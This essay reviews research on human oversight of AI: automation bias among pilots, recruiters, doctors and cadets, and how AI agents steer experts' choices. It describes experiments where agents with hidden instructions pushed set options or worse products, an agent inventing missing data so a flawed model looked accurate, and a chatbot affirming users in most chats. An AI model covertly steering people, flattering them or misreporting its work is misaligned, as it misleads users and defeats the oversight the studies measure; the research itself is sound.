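Few people let AI guide their political choices either. Ahead of the November 2026 elections, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. In the 2025 Swiss survey, 7% considered information from AI important for their political decisions, compared with 27% for traditional internet sources.

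## Recruiters, doctors and cadets: checking a system that is usually right

Many people who would accept AI in public decisions want a human to stay involved, as two-thirds of the Swiss did in 2023. This keeps humans in control only if the person involved notices the AI's mistakes and acts on them. But someone checking a very good system finds nearly every answer right, and may reasonably question whether she still needs to check.

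### Two kinds of error in the cockpit

The problem arose early in aviation. Human error caused many accidents, so the industry and its regulators automated more of the cockpit. In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues began studying the new errors this made possible, and called the tendency behind them automation bias. They published the experiment with 80 students and a simulated flight display in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented its results as a warning about modern cockpit design.

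The students often followed the aid's wrong prompts (commission errors) and missed events it didn't flag (omission errors). Only one student ignored all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although everyone remembered that the other instruments were always accurate. Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong prompts. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer. These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards, so they can't show cause and effect.

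The students don't seem to have skipped checks to concentrate on something else, since those with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult. In a second experiment, Skitka found that a second crew member made no detectable difference to either error.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, though the study's attempts to make them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so asking people whether they checked a system is a poor way to find out.

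According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

### What a check is worth

Inattention isn't the only reason to check less. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who can either accept an AI's answer or examine the case herself. Examining it always gives the right answer but costs her some effort. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and the effort costs $C$, checking pays only when

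$$P(\text{AI is wrong}) > C$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking a case subtracts 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she checks every case and gets them all right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she accepts all its answers and gets 15% wrong. Her employer gets worse decisions with the better AI, but she is better off, because accepting an answer is worth 0.85 to her on average and checking it is worth 0.8.

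In the full model, the AI's confidence varies from case to case, but the logic is the same. Decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the reviewer checks everything, or if the AI is perfect, because she doesn't need to check. Errors occur when the AI's quality is between these extremes. The model also implies that distrusting algorithms can be useful, since a reviewer who underestimates the AI keeps checking it.

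Both results depend on checks always being right, which Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity. Suppose instead that a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. Per 100 cases, she corrects 15 answers and spoils 7.5 if the AI is 75% accurate. If it is 85% accurate, she corrects 9 and spoils 8.5. Once the AI is more than about 86% accurate, her checks make the results worse, even without counting her time.

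Checking can still be worthwhile if the AI's errors do much more harm than the reviewer's. It may be worth checking a thousand scans to find one missed tumour, but it is hard to stay alert when the AI was right about the other 999.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters, at an average of about $40 an hour, to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. Each reviewed 44 applications and was told to consider only mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

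He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. All the recruiters judged the first four applications alone, and those with an AI used it for the next eight. After each of these 12 decisions, recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main results cover the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the groups with AI are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

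| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters followed a more accurate AI more often. They also spent over a third less time on each application with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one, which supports the idea that a better AI reduces effort. But "falling asleep" is a misleading description, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while the 75% AI slowed people down. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe it, since they opened about as many parts of each application as everyone else.

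The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). A ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence favoured the 75% AI more clearly, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters with the better AI scored slightly higher than those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes them as making worse decisions.

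Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time could have matched that accuracy by always following it. Using their own judgement made them about ten percentage points less accurate. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it about 15% of the time. On this view, recruiters relied on the AI too little. Both criticisms could be right, because someone can check too carelessly to find the AI's errors and still overrule it when it is right.

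Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in tone as well as accuracy. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

The 53% figure is also oddly low. If two judges are right 72% and 75% of the time and make their errors independently, they will agree on about 61% of applications without either following the other.

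More experienced recruiters gained about three points of accuracy from the 75% AI, while the others gained less than half a point. With the near-perfect AI, the experienced group gained 11 points and the others gained 17. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only if the AI makes mistakes they can spot.

### Cadets and a "well-tested" adviser

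The recruiters could test their AI for eight rounds, but a soldier may know only what her superiors tell her about a system's testing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) examined how such information affects reliance on AI among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to decide in each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers said this adviser either had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They randomly varied whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time under either description.

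Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
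| Adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Summary tables elsewhere in the study give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, with no explanation for the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. Cadets changed them nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no detectable difference. Neither factor had a detectable effect on the young, educated members of the public.

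The full sample of about 9,000 did respond to the description of testing. They also changed their answers more in harder rounds, and less if they had done well in practice. They followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer a half-trained AI to a half-trained human.

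Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, so the cadets who found it reassuring were trusting a performance claim they couldn't check.

Cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. In easier rounds, where people could see the right answer for themselves, an estimated 8% of cadets' answers changed to match the AI's wrong advice, compared with 18% of the public's. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

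A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure ability well. The groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart.

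Knowing more about AI probably doesn't explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues found no detectable link between AI background and following wrong advice. In the full public sample, people with more AI background switched to the AI's answer more often, up to about 0.42 on an index from 0 to 1, and less often beyond that. Cadets averaged 0.41 on a similar index, close to where the earlier results would predict the most switching.

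Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of cases. But the totals behind these percentages equal the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice, even advice that matched the person's first answer. So a cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI gave the same one seems to count as rejecting its advice. The percentages are too unreliable to show how common algorithm aversion was.

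Rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

Doctors make both errors when they use AI for diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 doctors who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In one part of the trial, the doctors judged each video alone and then again with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

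The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of judgements. The doctors were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI was right 85% of the time. In nearly 16% of cases, the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong even though the AI was right.

In most of those cases, the doctor had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. Doctors made 240 wrong first diagnoses where the AI was right, and corrected only 86 of them. They also made 70 correct first diagnoses where the AI was wrong, and changed 20 to the wrong answer. When Roser and colleagues asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, the doctors often couldn't give a specific reason and said it "did not feel right".

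Some of the changes were not due to the AI. In 11 cases, doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, perhaps because they had second thoughts when they saw the video again. The videos included far more cancers than doctors would normally see, so these error rates may not apply to ordinary practice.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have made about 16% more diagnoses correct. But it would also have introduced errors in the 55 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been about 11 percentage points. This is still twice what the doctors gained by deciding for themselves when to follow the AI.

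*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors similarly underused a language model. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Those who could consult the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

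In a more recent trial, wrong advice clearly did harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half had recommendations without errors.

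Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the second group's cases came with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were probably about 28 points lower, if the two groups did equally well on the rest. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used them.

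The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without AI.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came closer to testing what happens after people see an AI perform well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the AI's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

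The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. So even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different, incorrect rating about a fifth of the time. They all saw the perfect run of suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their following the wrong ones later.

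The following table compares people, machines and the two together in the studies that measured all three.

| Participants | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the cockpit aid | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Recruiters with the 85% AI | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Doctors judging Barrett's videos | 69% | 85% | 74% |
| Doctors in the 2024 trial (diagnostic score) | 74% | About 90% | 76% |

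The students' study is the classic demonstration of automation bias, but they were the only group to perform as well as the machine, because most of the advice they followed was good. The professionals kept more control over their decisions and mostly used it to overrule a system that was more accurate than they were. These comparisons count every error equally, so they don't show that deferring is safe when one particular error could kill someone.

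### Why average trust hides both errors

The same people trust an AI both too little and too much because they judge each answer separately, often by how plausible it looks to them. A plausible answer can be wrong, but on hard cases people have little else to judge by.

The doctors judging Barrett's videos could barely tell good advice from bad. They switched to the correct diagnosis 36% of the time when they started out wrong and the AI was right, and to the wrong one 29% of the time when they started out right and the AI was wrong. That difference could be due to chance. If these doctors had simply trusted the AI more, they would probably have accepted more of both its good and bad advice.

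The average switching rate doesn't show whether doctors switched when the AI was right. In those 310 cases, they switched 106 times, or 34% of the time. Another group could also switch 106 times, but only when the AI was right. Both groups would appear to trust the AI equally, but the second would get 40 more diagnoses right, because it would make 20 more corrections and avoid the first group's 20 mistaken switches.

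Questionnaires have the same weakness. The doctors in that trial who completed a survey rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 for videos without cancer and 3.4 for videos with it. Readers couldn't tell from these ratings that doctors kept most of the wrong diagnoses the AI could have corrected. West Point cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI, slightly above the public's 0.59, but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. The overall scores were similar partly because cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

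Researchers can avoid some of these problems by separating cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. But people still adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. This doesn't necessarily lower their accuracy, because someone who would have been wrong anyway gets the same score if she replaces her own mistake with the AI's, even though she has stopped relying on her own judgement.

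## Chatbots and AI agents: following advice without noticing

The recruiters and doctors could tell the AI's advice from their own work, and every case had a right answer. Neither is as clear when people work with an AI agent. An analyst who asks an agent to estimate a policy's effect also gets its suggestions about what to measure and which method to use. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions.

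### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial that tested that assumption. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what causes what) spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Some of the cooperative's members had signed up for a farm advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all members or end it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4% but hadn't defined productivity.

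The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, all of which are defensible.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
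| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Two careful analysts could use the same data to recommend opposite policies if one's choices gave an estimate of 5% and the other's gave 2%.

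For each of the four decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions. Across the four analytical decisions, they chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

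### How a coin toss reveals influence

The 86% match can't be explained by the agent and the analysts having the same training and liking the same methods, because a coin toss decided which option the agent recommended. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare and 20% would choose the other measure, whatever the agent recommended. The match rate would be 80% when the agent recommended yield per hectare and 20% when it recommended the other measure. Since the coin picks each option equally often, the average would be 50%. That average is the same however popular an option is, so any match rate reliably above 50% must come from the agent's influence.

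The trial can therefore measure influence without anyone knowing which option is right. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it. So in at least 72% of decisions, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. In most of the remaining matches, the agent happened to favour what the analyst would have chosen anyway.

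When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between experts and beginners, so expertise may still offer some protection, though not strong protection.

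The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend the policy their agent favoured, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.069). The coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran this second analysis as an exploration, so it needs repeating. But the earlier decisions plausibly shaped the recommendation, because someone who has accepted an agent's measure, method, sample and weights has little left to decide. The final recommendation may therefore be the least important decision for an analyst to keep for herself.

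KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points. A bigger limitation is that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and an agricultural economist with long-held views on crop yields might have been harder to sway.

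### What the analysts noticed

After the task, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that no participants suspected the agent's position was set in advance, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

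The evidence that the agent influenced people is stronger than the evidence that it planted ideas they mistook for their own. The researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, and people justifying a choice normally give reasons for it without naming whoever suggested it. A doctor explaining why she prescribed a drug, for example, will mention the patient's blood pressure but probably not the colleague who recommended the drug. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and nearly half of them didn't rate the recommendation as more their own.

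Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. The difference hardly matters to anyone who reads the report afterwards, because a manager who sees four well-argued choices and a signature can't tell that a coin flip decided most of them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

People were bad at noticing what influenced them long before AI. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. In the practitioners' trial, nobody worked with a human colleague who argued for randomly chosen options, so we don't know whether an AI agent is more influential than a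 confident colleague.

### Whether they were wrong to agree

Appropriate reliance can't be the standard for a choice between two defensible options, because neither is wrong. An analyst with no strong view about weighting isn't foolish to accept a good argument for counting every farm equally.

The analyses done with the agent may even have been better. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of them, compared with 55% of analyses done without AI. It also reports a median time of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without AI. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so they might have made more mistakes than the others even if they had used the agent.

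Deferring is more of a problem when many people do it. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned position picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If two analysts make the four analytical decisions independently, with an even chance of each option, they will agree on all four about 6% of the time. If each instead follows the same agent's preferences 86% of the time, that rises to about 33%. A board that commissioned two reports would take the agreement as confirmation, even though much of it came from the same agent. IT之家 says the researchers warn of such a false consensus among teams that use the same model.

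An AI agent with a hidden preference can do direct harm when it favors a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option increased the share of people who preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Yet in the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

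Telling people about an adviser's motives may not protect them either. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

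But the same openness to influence can help people when the advice is good. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used trading records from a US wealth management platform to study investors who adopted its AI assistant. They moved 7.6 percentage points of their investments from individual stocks to index funds. This reduced the expected return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by more among those who had been least diversified.

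### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied tasks that do have right answers. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's judgement as one's own with little scrutiny, and contrast it with offloading, where a person uses a tool such as a calculator as part of her own reasoning. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total, according to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

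In the first study, people solved seven logic puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

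People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Since right advice added 25 points and wrong advice took away 15, the chatbot would raise people's average score if it was right more than about 38% of the time. Someone who had used decent chatbots before would have had good reason to rely on this one. Shaw says that surrender isn't necessarily bad and can make people faster and more accurate. But a person who accepts 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers will miss most of its mistakes.

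Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) rejected more of them.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy overall, but people still relied heavily on the chatbot. In the third, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the others.

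Since participants got the bonus and the feedback together, we can't tell which of them helped. Feedback seems more likely to me, because someone who copies an answer and is immediately told it was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes. Few people get that kind of feedback when they ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash.

"Surrender" also describes a state of mind, which these results can't show directly. Someone who thinks about a wrong answer for a minute and finds it convincing gets the same score as someone who copies it without reading the explanation.

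### The disappearance of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes how willing people are to admit they don't know an answer, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model was nearly always wrong.

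In the first four experiments in the table, including the repeat of the first, participants with AI could ask for its answer to each question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
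|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", but they also gave fewer correct answers. In the third experiment without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%, so on at least 17 of every 100 questions, someone who would have been right without the AI answered wrongly or declined to answer.

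Financial stakes helped a little. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's answer less often in the second and third experiments, and gave more correct answers in all three. But even in the third experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, only 8% of responses with AI were "I don't know", compared with 41% without it. At those rates, a participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 3 cents.

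AI also raised participants' confidence. In the second experiment without stakes, they rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of this gap arises because people who say "I don't know" presumably report low confidence, and hardly anyone with AI said it. But even if everyone who said it without AI had rated their confidence at zero, the average for the other participants without AI would have been only about 36.

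Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation. I don't think this follows. Whether relying on a source is sensible depends on what you can know about it, and participants got no feedback. When the researchers gave the questions to stronger models, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest one. A participant who expected an AI to know the colour of a football kit was making a reasonable guess about AI in general, even though it was wrong about this one.

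More worryingly, people gave up answers they could have got right, and did so less often when a few cents were at stake. The advice was equally bad with and without the money, so at least some people could have doubted it but hadn't bothered to. They may also have looked up answers elsewhere when money was involved, but the researchers didn't record this. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

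### What people say about AI advice and what they do with it

If people don't realise how much they follow an AI, their opinion of its advice may not reflect how much it influences them. In investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, Kappes and colleagues found that most participants preferred advice from a human, but AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did.

Maier, Wong and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in a study of donations, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026). They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. The final sample of 572 included the people who acted as advisers.

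| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI much more highly than the human advisers, but the differences in donations could be due to chance. The ratings aren't surprising, given that the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge and wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525.

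The results don't rule out an effect of the AI on donations. The data were about five times as likely if the AI and human advisers had the same effect as if their effects differed. The evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weaker, as the data were only 2.4 times as likely if it made no difference as if it did. The published figures are compatible with the AI reducing the average donation by as much as £10.

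One reason for the similar donations is that the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively when they named a sum. Yet when the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to the participant. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and an adviser who mostly agrees with people can earn their trust without changing their minds.

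This is probably the main difference from the practitioners' trial, where the agent argued for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes another experiment in which the AI had a goal. It was told to raise money and competed with professional canvassers for real donations. People rated its arguments as stronger and said it taught them more. Given Maier and colleagues' results, though, such ratings shouldn't count as evidence that anyone gave more.

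About a third of the people with a human adviser in the donation study didn't believe they had talked to a human, even though Maier and colleagues had assured them there was no deception. The results for donations and the main ratings were the same when these people were left out.

People's general attitude to delegation may not predict what they do either. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while using an AI agent for 30 minutes on a task from a real hiring process. The professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left.

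The agent, when left to itself, invented the missing information from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The model therefore seemed about 90% accurate but had no real predictive value. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error, although the instructions mentioned the gap in the data.

Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit something invalid. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work wasn't rated any better. The study had only 20 participants, so these are ideas for larger studies to test, which is how Ma and colleagues present them.

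### Control without a decision to cede it

None of the 50 analysts agreed to let the agent choose the measure of productivity. Formally, they only took advice, the mildest way to cede control, but the agent often settled the question before they had considered it. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the last film experiment, participants hadn't even asked for the AI's answer.

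People also followed the AI without seeing evidence that it was better. A preference chosen by coin toss can't be better than its alternative on average, and the analysts had no record of the agent's earlier judgement calls. People followed the film model even though it was nearly always wrong.

Claude Code's coding skill may still have increased its influence on the analysts. They watched it write working code for an hour, and the experiment with grammar, travel and pictures showed that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. Some analysts may have reasoned that an agent this good at statistics programming would also know how to weight farms. The trial can't test this, because every agent was equally competent. Giving some analysts an agent that made visible coding mistakes would show how much its influence on judgement calls depends on its coding skill.

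This kind of influence is also hard to find in company records. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, users were recorded as making most of the decisions about what to do. If an analyst reads her agent's argument for yield per hectare and then types "use yield per hectare", the decision could easily be logged as hers.

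## What oversight needs when the AI is usually right

An official who signs off on an AI's decisions can do better than the analysts if she knows where to look for mistakes and has a reason to look. Both conditions become harder to meet as the AI improves. A good record is a sound reason to check less, but reviewers then get less practice at finding errors and may not notice if the AI gets worse.

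### Fewer errors, but a larger share gets through

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to decide 1,000 claims a month, and an official reviews every decision. The first AI makes 100 errors, and she catches 60% of them. The office then buys a better AI, which makes 10 errors. She now rarely sees an error, reads faster and catches 20% of them.

| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 10 |
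| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 40 | 8 |
| Share of errors that reach claimants | 40% | 80% |

Claimants are much better off with the second AI. The official understandably pays less attention when reviewing its work. At five minutes a claim, she spends 83 hours a month on reviews. That comes to 1.4 hours for each error she catches with the first AI and 42 hours with the second. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment likewise spent less time on each application when their AI was more accurate.

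The fall from 60% to 20% is invented, but people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

The office may also misjudge how good its AI is. If it counts only the errors that the official catches, the drop from 60 to 2 looks like a thirtyfold improvement, when the real one is tenfold. And if the AI had stayed the same while she became less attentive, the number she caught would still have fallen from 60 to 20. The office could easily conclude that the AI had improved, and cut her hours.

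If all errors do about the same harm, the lower catch rate doesn't outweigh the benefit of the better AI. The better AI would have to make 50 errors a month, five times its usual number, for as many to reach claimants as under the first AI. But the lower catch rate matters more if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose two of the first AI's 100 monthly errors were severe, such as cutting off a family's only income, and the better AI made fewer small errors but just as many severe ones. The average number of severe errors reaching claimants would then double, from 0.8 a month to 1.6.

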